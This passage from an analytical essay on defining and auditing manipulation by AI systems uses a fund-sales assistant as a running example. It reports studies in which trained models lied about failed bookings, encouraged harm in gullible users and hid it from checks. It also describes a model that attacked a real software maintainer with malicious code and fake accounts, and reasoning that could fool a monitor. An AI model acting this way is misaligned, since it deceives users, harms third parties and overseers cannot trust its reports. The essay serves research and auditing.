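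Pepp and colleagues prefer to revise the concept of manipulation. The alternatives are to dismiss the claim that this algorithm manipulates people as loose talk, or to keep the requirement of intent and look for a guilty person behind the machine, though here there is none. They argue, partly on practical grounds, that these algorithms may threaten people's autonomy and that companies should take precautions before releasing them even if no engineer meant any harm. Philosophers call this kind of revision ameliorative because it changes a concept to make it serve its purpose. Klenk notes that it is unresolved how far usefulness should outweigh accuracy in choosing a definition.

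The revised definition counts a behaviour as manipulation only if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and this tendency partly explains why the behaviour occurs. The second requirement is a selection criterion. The algorithm meets it, since it shows the insurrection videos partly because such videos keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. The stranger does not manipulate Daniel, because the stranger's face does not look the way it does because of its effect on him.

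Selection for effect does not require a mind. Some orchids have flowers that look like female bees because plants with such flowers attracted more male bees, which spread their pollen. A program that tests designs and keeps the most successful can produce a misleading web page in much the same way. The criterion also covers messages that fail to mislead anyone, since it depends on how a message tends to work and whether it was kept for that reason.

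Selection for effect is not enough to identify manipulation, because good teaching is selected for its effect too. A teacher keeps using an explanation of fractions because pupils understand it. Carroll and colleagues describe software that chooses the order of maths exercises and would be useless if it did not change what pupils believe. It differs from the Instagram algorithm in how it changes beliefs. The selection criterion therefore has to be combined with a process criterion, and the combination has the difficulties of whichever process criterion is chosen.

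Many messages also work in more than one way. Suppose that adding the line about regret to the fund message brings in ten more buyers per hundred. Eight of them had overlooked a real cost of waiting, and two were simply rattled. The firm might have kept the line because of the eight alone. But suppose it also tried a calmer sentence that gave the same information and brought in only the eight. If the firm then chose the line about regret because it sold more, the two rattled buyers explain the choice. Whether pressure explains the use of a message therefore depends on which alternatives the firm rejected in its favor.

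Klenk's account classifies the assistant whose honest explanations sell best as manipulative, because it would not explain anything if explanations did not increase sales. Pepp and colleagues' account does not, because the explanations work by helping customers reason. Their account seems closer to what the customer would say, and it gives the firm a reason to prefer honest methods when they sell as well as dishonest ones.

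### Incentives in a causal diagram

Training can select a behaviour only if the behaviour affects the reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse this with causal influence diagrams, which show what a system chooses, what it is rewarded for and what lies between. A diagram for the fund assistant needs only three nodes:

message → customer's state → reward

The message is a *decision node*, which the system controls. The customer's state is a *structure node*, and the reward is a *utility node*. Each arrow means that one node can causally affect the next. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable exactly when arrows lead from the decision through that variable to the reward. Here they lead through the customer's state, so the system may gain by changing it.

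Whether it gains depends on the numbers. Suppose a plain message leaves customers calm and a pressing one makes them anxious. 20% of calm customers buy, as do 30% of anxious ones. Each sale earns a reward of 1, and the message affects sales in no other way. The best policy is to send the pressing message, which gives an expected reward of 0.3. To test for an incentive, we keep the pressing message but imagine the customer in the state the plain message would have produced. The expected reward then falls to 0.2.

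In general, let *U* be the reward, and let *U*(*X*<sub>*d*</sub>) be the reward when the variable *X* takes the value it would have had under decision *d* and everything else follows the system's actual policy. The system has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if the expected values of *U*(*X*<sub>*d*</sub>) and *U* differ for every optimal policy. If calm and anxious customers were equally likely to buy, both expected values would be 0.2 and there would be no incentive, although the diagram would look the same.

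A designer can remove the incentive to manipulate users by changing the reward. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. It may earn more by making users more emotional, because emotional users could be easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from each user's *original* opinions. The system then earns nothing extra by changing those opinions, but it is still rewarded for showing users posts they already want. The incentive could return if the separate model learned from users whom earlier posts had already changed.

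The diagram does not show whether an influence is good or bad. "Customer's state" could mean anxiety or a better understanding of fees, and the maths software has the same kind of path through its pupils' beliefs. An auditor could draw anxiety and understanding as separate nodes, but she would need a process criterion to decide which one matters. Carroll and colleagues add that the right nodes can be unclear, because an AI system may not divide up the world as people do. When they wrote in 2023, nobody had applied these diagrams to language models.

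Carroll and colleagues also distinguish having an incentive from acting on it. A system may never discover a kind of pressure that would be rewarded, because it had too little data or training, or because it settled on another strategy that worked fairly well. It may also use pressure once while trying out actions at random. Carroll and colleagues regard that as an accident even if the reward favoured it, and they use intent to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. A selection criterion can make the same distinction without intent, by testing whether training made the pressure more common *because* it was rewarded.

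### Training on the approval of gullible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this happens. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers trained it to produce more replies like those rated highly. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

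In four kinds of conversation, users talked to the model as a therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft, asked it to book a flight with a tool that always failed, asked whether to try something harmful, or asked about politics. The model initially behaved well in almost all of them, except for some of its advice about harmful actions and its frequent agreement with users' politics. Within a few rounds, it had learned to encourage the temptations, claim that failed bookings had gone through, and leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions. Problematic behaviour also increased in larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters.

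In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made most of the users sensible. The rest, as few as 2%, were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and gave it good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to do this with the minority and to give everyone else proper advice. It told the two groups apart by hints in the users' background information, even when the text did not call anyone gullible.

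Such targeting makes random checks unreliable. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of its users, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests may also miss the misbehavior. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language often barely changed after the training, and they did not change at all when 2% of users were gullible.

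The obvious remedies did not work well. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, improved benchmark scores but did not reduce the harm much. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, which would have counted as an improvement on a checklist limited to lies. But the model learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

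When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad, it almost always justified encouraging harm by appealing to the user's own good. This reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply. Taken at face value, though, it would make the model resemble Noggle's sincere adviser, so Noggle's intent criterion would not classify the model as manipulative. The selection criterion would, because the encouragement had become common through rewards from gullible users.

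The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers had instructed them to reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on such feedback, but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues call their setup for advice about harmful actions unrealistic, but argue that the result still matters because a small minority of users was enough to produce it. El and Zou later trained models on simulated shoppers and found much smaller changes, though they counted only misstatements.

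Real users' approval already serves as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on users' "Love" reactions to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. A model learns to predict, from up to ten turns of conversation, whether a reply will get one, and its prediction is used as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The predicted reaction sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because people seldom like being refused. This falls well short of manipulation, but it is the same kind of pressure that Williams and colleagues simulated, and it presumably explains why the chatbot's training included a separate reward for safety.

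### What an auditor would compare

To apply the selection criterion to the fund assistant, an auditor would want to compare its behavior before and after it was trained on sales. She could use the cue counts that Akbulut and colleagues call propensity, ideally for customers unaffected by the Friday deadline. But training changes many things at once, so she would also want versions trained with a different reward. The figures below are invented.

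| Version of the assistant | Replies that press the deadline on customers it does not affect |
|---|---|
| Before sales training | 5% |
| After sales training | 20% |
| After the same training, with sales results shuffled among conversations | 6% |
| After training on how well the chosen fund suits the customer | 3% |

Shuffling breaks the link between what the assistant wrote and whether the customer bought, but leaves the amount of training and the number of sales unchanged. The 14-point gap between the second and third rows is therefore the best estimate of the effect of rewarding sales. The last row shows that training the assistant to advise well does not necessarily have this effect.

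The sales reward might still have favoured something other than pressure. If longer messages sell better and also mention deadlines more often, the reward will increase pressure even if pressure has no effect on sales. To check, the auditor could delete the deadline from a random half of the messages and see whether sales fall. If they fall among customers to whom the deadline doesn't apply, pressure probably caused some of the sales, since the deadline gave these customers no good reason to buy. This experiment also provides evidence for the process criterion.

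A before-and-after comparison can also miss selection. Suppose the original model pressed the deadline in 20% of these replies and still does after training, so the sales reward appears to have had no effect. Developers usually train for honesty at the same time, and without the sales reward that training might have cut the rate to 5%. Detecting this requires a comparison with a version trained without the reward. Such comparisons change how the system is trained, whereas other tests vary what a finished system is told.

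They also require extensive access. An auditor needs the earlier model, the reward and the means to retrain, and few developers would retrain a large model several times for an audit. Williams and colleagues point out that only the party that trained the model can even look for bad behaviour on the kinds of conversation used in training. Evidence is sometimes easier to get. If the deployer tried several system prompts and kept the one that produced the most sales, the selection took place outside the model, and a log of the rejected prompts with their sales figures would show it.

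### Copied sales talk

Imitation is harder to classify because the selection may have happened long before the system existed. Copywriters learned that "people who waited regret it" sells, so they used it often, and a model trained on their copy learned to write it. The line therefore appears in the fund message partly because of its effect on earlier readers, and Pepp and colleagues do not specify in their condition how far back an explanation may reach.

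If any earlier selection counts, the message can be manipulative even though nobody has ever rewarded the assistant for a sale. This is partly plausible, because the customer receives words that people chose to hurry readers like her. But it also counts too many cases as manipulation. Someone learning English might pick up the same phrase from adverts and repeat it to a friend without realising its effect. The phrase is common because it works on people, yet few would say that the learner manipulates her friend.

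It seems better to count only selection that acted on the system itself or on how the firm uses it. Training on text rewards a model for predicting the next word regardless of how that word affects readers, so the model would also have learned a phrase that put customers off if it were equally common. On this narrower reading, imitation is more like the example of the stranger's face than that of the Instagram algorithm.

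An auditor could look for the difference by comparing the final assistant with the model after training on text alone. If imitation fully explains the line, it should be about as common in both. A large increase in the final assistant points to later training, and the comparisons with a changed reward could then show whether sales were responsible.

Imitation can also turn into selection without any change in the wording. Suppose the firm tries two assistants for a month and keeps the one that sells more. If it sold more because its copied sales talk hurried people into buying, the sales talk is now there partly because of its effect. A message that was accidental in the first month is then manipulative in the second, which is odd from the customer's point of view. But by then the firm has had a chance to see the sales figures, so it is reasonable to expect more of it.

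### How the four origins of the fund message fare

These accounts differ most from the intent criterion in *Sales training*, because most intent-based definitions would probably find that nobody involved was manipulative. Klenk's account counts the message as manipulative even if it told people something useful, because only its success in selling explains it. Pepp and colleagues' account counts it as manipulative if it sold by hurrying people past their own judgement, but not if it sold by telling them something useful.

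In the *commission* case, the firm wants the sale whether or not the customer sees a reason to buy, so the message is manipulative on Klenk's account. Sincerely believing in Fund B does not excuse the firm, as it did under Noggle's definition. The selection criterion applies to the instruction to hide the commission, assuming the firm gave it because customers who know about commissions buy less. It may not apply to the line about regret, which the firm did not ask for and the model may have copied.

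*Imitation* is not manipulative on the narrower reading of the selection criterion. Whether it is manipulative on Klenk's account is less certain. The model's training on text was not aimed at getting customers to buy, but the assistant's function in the firm may be to sell funds. If that function explains why the customer received the message, the message meets both of Klenk's conditions.

In the *advice* case, the message is not manipulative on either account, provided one sets aside Klenk's argument that software cannot grasp reasons. The message mentions the deadline because it gives this customer a reason to act. If the warning is an honest mistake, it is still not manipulative on either account, although it could be on Barnhill's process criterion. Training favoured warnings about deadlines because they usually help people, so even if this warning worries her needlessly, that worry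 does not explain why she received it.

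## Formal definitions of machine intent and the behavioural tests they allow

If the fund assistant can have an aim of its own, an auditor can apply an intent criterion to it directly, without looking for a guilty person at the firm. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of intention that a program could meet. Most require knowing the system's goals and beliefs, but one requires only observing how its behaviour changes.

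### What the assistant presses for

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe an agent by the situations it considers possible, the probability it assigns to each, and a utility function that scores every outcome. Such an agent intended an *action* if it performed it, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to bring more utility.

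Suppose a sale gives the assistant a utility of 10, and pressing the customer lowers its utility by 1, perhaps because its training also penalised pushy replies. She buys with probability 0.6 if the assistant presses her and 0.4 if it describes the funds neutrally. Pressing then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, compared with 0.4 × 10 = 4 for a neutral description, so the assistant intentionally presses her.

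To find out what it was pressing *for*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask which outcomes gave it a reason. An agent that does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* if some set *O′* containing *O* satisfies

EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a′*, with *O′* as it would be under *a*)

and no smaller part of *O′* does. EU is the agent's expected utility, and the maximum runs over a chosen "reference set" of alternatives *a′*. In other words, once the outcomes in *O′* are settled the way the action would have settled them, some alternative is at least as good, and the agent has no further reason for the action.

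In the fund example, suppose the neutral description sold the fund as often as pressing the customer does. It would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to the assistant, more than the 5 that pressing is worth. Without that change it is worth only 4. Since matching the sales rate reverses which option is better, the assistant intends to affect whether the customer buys. If pressing also adds her to a mailing list that is worth nothing to the assistant, giving the neutral description the same effect leaves pressing at 5 and the neutral description at 4, so joining the list is a side effect. The larger set *O′* handles agents with several aims. If pressing also won newsletter subscriptions that justified the effort on their own, the assistant would switch to the neutral description only if it produced both sales and subscriptions as often as pressing does.

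The choice of reference set matters for intent much as the choice of baseline matters for measuring effects. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. An auditor who wants to know why the assistant presses customers should therefore compare pressing with a neutral recommendation. Comparing it with silence would mix in the assistant's reasons for recommending anything.

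Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately from intent, and their definition of blame depends less on the agent's state of mind. The degree of blame for a bad outcome is its probability given the action minus its probability given an alternative, reduced if the alternative would have been more burdensome for the agent. For an unsuitable purchase, the assistant's degree of blame is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, with no reduction because neutrality is less burdensome. The probabilities can be the ones the agent *should* have had, so a doctor who never read a drug's warnings is still to blame. Blame in this sense is closer to Baron's recklessness than to an aim.

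### Conditions from criminal law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws on the way courts decide what a defendant intended. An agent directly intends a result by performing an action if it meets four conditions:

1. *Free agency.* It could have chosen another action.
2. *Knowledge.* It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. *Foreseeable causality.* By its own current estimate, the action can foreseeably cause the result.
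4. *Aim.* Either it aims at or desires the result (explicit aim), or, by its own estimate, another available action was less likely to cause the result (implicit aim).

An attempt can count as intentional even if success is unlikely or the attempt fails. Examples include Satan's temptation of Christ and a sales message that sells nothing.

Implicit aim lets a court find intent without direct evidence of desire. Ashton's example is a person who points a loaded gun at someone's head and fires it. But taken literally, the condition is very broad. A patient who has a rotten tooth pulled could have stayed at home, which was less likely to hurt, so she would count as directly intending her own pain. Ashton's list of requirements instead classes that pain as *oblique* intent, which covers side effects that the agent foresees as almost certain but may not want. Carroll and colleagues summarise the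 fourth condition differently, as requiring that the result benefit the system. Their version excludes the patient's pain, but applying it requires knowing what benefits the system.

Oblique intent matters for manipulation because a firm may know that its messages make customers anxious without wanting them to be anxious. In English law it can be enough for murder, as when someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance and knows that the passengers will die. Ashton (2021) adds it to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*. One way to judge whether the side effect was certain enough is to assume that the plan succeeds, so a bomber cannot argue that the bomb would probably have failed. The difference between direct and oblique intent resembles a difference between two accounts of manipulation. Noggle's manipulator wants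 the target to be moved by a bad reason, while Mills's only has to know that the reason is bad.

### Replacing beliefs and utilities with behaviour

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

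The full definition replaces actions with *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions, and adds *settings*, each of which fixes everything that is outside the agent's control. An agent following policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of *O* in a setting *e* if there is a set of variables *Y* containing *O*, and a set of settings for each variable (including *e* for those in *O*), such that some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

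E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] ≤ E<sub>π̂</sub>[*U*, with *Y* as it would be under π in those settings]

and no smaller sets do. *U* is the agent's total utility.

The settings allow a more precise verdict on the fund assistant. Suppose 40% of customers would buy Fund B either way, 20% would buy only if pressed, and 40% would never buy. Fixing the sale for the middle group raises the value of neutrality from 4 to 6, and fixing it for the others adds nothing. The assistant therefore intentionally causes only the sales to the middle group. By contrast, under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a *particular* outcome, as Ward and colleagues describe it, an agent can intend outcomes it could not influence, such as sales to customers who would have bought anyway.

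So far the auditor still needs the assistant's utilities and its beliefs about what its messages do. Ward and colleagues' *behavioural* definition needs neither. If Γ(*M*) is the policy the system adopts in environment *M*, it behaviourally intends an outcome when

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*, with *Y* as it would be under π in those settings)

and, again, no smaller sets will do. Put simply, the system changes what it does once the outcome is guaranteed.

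Ward and colleagues prove that the subjective and behavioural definitions agree under two assumptions. The system must choose the policy that maximises its utility under every change to its environment, and it must depart from the alternative policy only when doing so brings strictly more utility. The behavioural definition implies the subjective one because, if an optimal system switches policy once the sale is guaranteed, the new policy must be at least as good as the old one in that situation, which is what the subjective definition requires.

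| Definition | Refers to the system's beliefs | Refers to its utilities or desires | What an auditor can observe instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Yes | Yes | The action, and that alternatives existed |
| Ashton, explicit aim | Yes | Yes | That alternatives existed, and whether the system could detect the result |
| Ashton, implicit aim | Yes | No | The same |
| Ward and colleagues, subjective | Yes | Yes | The policy it followed |
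| Ward and colleagues, behavioural | No | No | Whether the policy changes when an outcome is fixed |

The approach in the last row still requires the auditor to supply a causal model of the situation, and the system has to be using roughly the same one.

### Acting as if it had an aim

Some researchers attribute intent to machines without claiming that machines have intentions in any deeper sense. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use a definition from Carroll and colleagues under which a system manipulates if it intentionally and covertly "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human". They judge intent from behaviour alone and make no assumption about the computation behind it. Under this approach, an auditor may attribute an aim to a system if doing so predicts its behaviour well.

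An aim attributed to an assistant has to predict more about its behaviour than a simpler description would. The description "the assistant mentions deadlines" predicts that it will mention them to every customer. The description "the assistant wants sales, and values a sale at 10 and using deadline pressure at −1" predicts that it will pressure only customers whose chance of buying would rise by more than 10 percentage points. If pressure would raise a customer's chance from 0.40 to 0.45, the expected value is 3.5 with pressure and 4 without it, so the assistant should not pressure her. An auditor who finds that it does not pressure her has a reason to attribute the aim to it.

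An obvious objection is that this behavioural definition describes something other than intent as people ordinarily understand it. A thermostat also stops heating once the room is sure to stay warm, but nobody thinks it has the kind of intent that makes a human manipulator blameworthy. Ward and colleagues concede that their definition could ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, though they consider it more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. Nyholm, who ties manipulation to vice and responsibility, could accept every prediction about the assistant and still deny that it manipulates anyone.

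The objection seems right about blame. But the intent criterion was also meant to separate manipulation from accidents, and as-if intent is enough for that. The stranger in the shop, for example, would have looked the same whatever Daniel went on to buy, so any influence on his choice was accidental.

A more serious gap is that the formal definitions do not establish that the assistant intends the badness of its means, which Noggle requires. Suppose pressure works by making the customer hurry, and hurried customers buy with probability 0.6. If she were going to hurry anyway, neutrality would be worth 6 to the assistant and pressing 5, so it intends her to hurry as a means to the sale. But it gains nothing from the hurry being *unjustified*, because a real deadline that made her hurry just as much would be just as likely to produce a sale. The definitions can therefore establish only that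 the assistant intends the result and the means, which may satisfy Baron.

### Changing the facts around the fund assistant

The auditor cannot set the chance of a sale to 0.6, but she can tell the assistant that the customer has already signed for Fund B. The sale is then certain whether or not the assistant presses, so pressing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and staying neutral is worth 10. An assistant that pressed in order to make the sale should therefore stop. An imitator that repeats stock sales lines in every situation keeps pressing.

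This test is not enough, because a sincere adviser that wanted the customer to own the fund before the deadline would also stop once she had signed. The auditor therefore needs a second test that moves the commission to Fund A and keeps the fees, the returns and the customer's circumstances the same. If the recommendation also moves to Fund A, it depended on the commission, because a sincere adviser would have no reason to change it.

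An assistant trained on sales can still look like the adviser in both tests. It aims to make a sale, and which fund earns the commission may not affect its recommendation. To tell them apart, the auditor can change the customer's needs so that Fund A now suits her better.

| Origin of the message | She has already signed | The commission moves to Fund A | Fund A now suits her better |
|---|---|---|---|
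| Commission | Stops pressing | Recommends Fund A | Still recommends Fund B |
| Sales training | Stops pressing | Still recommends Fund B | Recommends whichever fund is easier to sell |
| Imitation | Keeps pressing | Still recommends Fund B | Still recommends Fund B |
| Advice | Stops pressing | Still recommends Fund B | Recommends Fund A |

Real systems will depart from these predictions, which describe simple cases. Human salesmen stop pitching after the customer signs, so a model that imitates whole conversations may learn to stop too. An assistant trained to make sales may have had no training examples of customers who had already signed, and may keep pitching because it was trained to pitch. A firm's assistant may also weigh the commission against the customer's interests, in which case it recommends the fund with the higher commission only when the two funds suit her about equally.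 Widening the price gap between the funds would show how much extra she would have to pay before the assistant stopped recommending the one with the higher commission.

The tests also require different levels of access. An auditor posing as a customer can say that she has signed or describe different needs, but she has to edit the system prompt to move the commission.

### What such tests have found

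The e-book experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro came close to the commission test, because the researchers picked the sponsored titles at random and most readers still followed the chatbot's lead and chose one. But the researchers had given the chatbot its aim, so the result mainly confirms that the method can detect an aim.

Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural definition to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put a coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Training had rewarded this agent for getting coins, so inferring a system's aim from its reward can be misleading. A second agent, trained with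 coins in varied places, changed its route when the coin moved.

They also tested the definition on GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it told him to take the aspirin. Because its advice changed once help was coming, the model counts under the behavioural definition as having intended him to get medical help. In another test, GPT-4 had the secret goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned bananas, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting.

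The apple is a useful control because a language model may change its reply after almost any change in the prompt. An auditor of the fund assistant would likewise want to mention an irrelevant purchase, check that the assistant keeps pressing, and collect many replies to each version of the prompt. Ward and colleagues show single exchanges and count any difference in meaning as a change of policy.

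Their last example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the definition implies that GPT-4 had been translating *in order to* teach him how to make a bomb. More plausibly, the added sentence, which was meant to guarantee an outcome, also revealed what the text was about or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. "She has already signed" could mislead in a similar way if it prompts the assistant to consider complaints and regulators.

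### Replaying an attack on a software maintainer

The most detailed recent use of counterfactual tests followed an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure him into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

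During the attack, the model called its targets "personas", so one explanation was that it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. This would make the model like Louis, a character Ward and colleagues borrow from the philosophical literature. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He does not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he does not know the man is his uncle.

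Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI. During long tasks, models periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model continued from each version for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

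After about four additions, the model began to say more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. It still continued the attack in all 25 replays, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

These results count heavily against mistaken identity as an excuse, because stronger evidence about who the maintainer was did not stop the attack, while a prohibition mostly did. But each replay began with the attack already under way, so the experiment is better evidence about continuing an attack than about starting one.

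The answers are also weaker evidence of belief than they may seem. As the task went on, the model said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing it saw supported this. It may have known the truth when asked, then persuaded itself otherwise while working. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked when they had said that doing so would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

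The replays also don't establish what the model was trying to achieve. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably trying to complete its task, but the edits they describe changed facts about the target and did not guarantee the outcome. The equivalent of telling the fund assistant that the customer has signed would be to give the model the flag, or tell it that the maintainer had already accepted the code, and see whether the fake accounts stopped posting.

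The researchers then built 100 other simulated scenarios in which a hacking task offers a route through an uninvolved third party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. These rates may be a poor measure of how far each model will go to finish a task, because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, which may explain some of their restraint.

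### Written reasoning as evidence of aims

The models in these experiments wrote out their reasoning before acting, and AISI's researchers could read it in full. This reasoning helped most where behaviour alone was ambiguous. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a delivery rate of zero, but when they held back from an attack, GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. One would therefore expect GPT-5.5 to attack more often if attacking became easier.

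The reasoning was a very incomplete record of what a model takes into account. In the replays, it addressed possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the models attacked, depending on the model. An auditor looking for a statement that the attack would hurt someone but was needed to get the flag would usually not have found one.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models whether the maintainer was real, and collected 15 kinds of invalid argument from their answers. All 15 favoured the conclusion that he was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 often pointed out that his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that he must be an AI himself, though many human programmers have such a file. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company.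 A first look at its hidden reasoning showed the same pattern.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They usefully suggest treating a model's explanations as more behaviour to predict, not as testimony. A merely confused model should make mistakes in both directions, whereas one whose conclusions depend on what would let it finish the task should make mostly mistakes that favour finishing. The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and people tend to overlook bad arguments for conclusions they know to be true.

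This kind of reasoning is awkward for an intent criterion because, taken literally, it makes the attacker look something like Noggle's sincere adviser, as the scratchpads did in Williams and colleagues' experiment. A fund assistant could write that the customer will surely be happier with Fund B, and a monitor that relied on that statement would classify the recommendation as good advice. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident in which Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed an attack for this reason. Moving the commission to another fund would still expose the assistant if its recommendation moved with the commission and its explanation changed to match.

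### Looking inside the model

A model's utilities and beliefs might also be detectable in its activations, so that they would not have to be inferred from its behaviour or its prose. Carroll and colleagues describe two encouraging results. Researchers found activity patterns in agents playing capture-the-flag that corresponded to facts about the game, such as the status of the flag. Others found evidence that a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game kept track of the state of the board. Ward and colleagues cite a supporting theoretical result that an agent that performs nearly optimally under many changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

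All three concern what a system represents about the world, which corresponds to its beliefs, and do not reveal its aims. The fund assistant might well represent whether a customer feels hurried, but an honest adviser would need to represent that too, if only to slow her down. To connect the representation to an aim, a researcher would have to alter it and see what the assistant does next. If the assistant stopped pressing once its activations indicated that the customer was already in a hurry, that would suggest it had been pressing in order to hurry her. This is Ward and colleagues' behavioural test again, applied to the assistant's representation of the customer instead of to the conversation. No sentence in the prompt can alert the assistant to the test, but the method requires white-box access and confidence that the researcher has found the right representation.

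## The argument that intent standards are empty for outside auditors

Moving a commission from one fund to another, or altering a model's activations, requires an auditor whom the firm or the developer has let in. Many auditors can do neither. A critic could turn this into an argument against defining manipulation by its aim at all:

1. An auditor can use a standard only if the evidence available to her can show whether a system meets it.
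2. An outside auditor has only the system's outputs.
3. Any set of outputs fits many different goals.
4. A standard that depends on the system's goals is therefore empty for outside auditors.

Carroll and colleagues come close to this position. They point out that parts of the formal definitions of intent are hard to apply without knowing the system's utility function and its model of the world, and that a language model's world model is implicit and hard to access. They also report that Kenton and colleagues' definition of AI manipulation avoids intent entirely, but they do not conclude that everyone should do the same.

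### What "empty" could mean

The conclusion is ambiguous. It might mean that there is *no fact* about what the assistant aims at, so the claim that it was trying to hurry the customer is neither true nor false. It might mean that there is a fact but *no evidence*, because nothing the auditor can obtain bears on it. Or it might mean that there is *too little evidence*, because what she can obtain is too weak or too expensive to act on.

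If there is no fact about what an AI system intends, opening the developer's records would not help, and the developer could not apply the standard either. If there is a fact but the auditor lacks evidence of it, more access might solve the problem. How much evidence the auditor needs depends on how they plan to use it, since a request for documents needs less support than a fine.

The argument's premises only concern what auditors can find out, so it cannot show that there is no fact about what the system intended. That conclusion needs a separate argument, such as one based on Nyholm's doubts about whether machines are agents in the relevant sense. Even that argument would rule out only the *system's* intent. There would still be a fact about whether the firm told the assistant to push Fund B, and the evidence would be a system prompt or a commission agreement, the sort of document that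 investigators of ordinary fraud look for. The argument that intent standards are empty is therefore most serious when no person aimed to push the fund, as when the pressure came from sales training or the model's own tendencies.

### What makes a claim true and what supports it

The premise about usable standards allows a standard to mention things an auditor cannot observe. If a man poisons his aunt's tea to inherit her house, he intends her death whether or not anyone ever finds the poison. His intention makes the accusation true, while his debts, the receipt from the chemist and the messages he deleted are evidence for it. Courts regularly infer intent from circumstances like these, because no juror can observe an intention directly. Ashton's example of the person who fires a loaded gun at someone's head works the same way.

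The premise also leaves open how strongly the evidence must "show" that a system meets the standard. If the evidence must rule out every alternative, hardly any standard is usable, including the standard that a medicine must work. A more reasonable requirement is that the evidence make it clearly more likely, or clearly less likely, that the system meets the standard.

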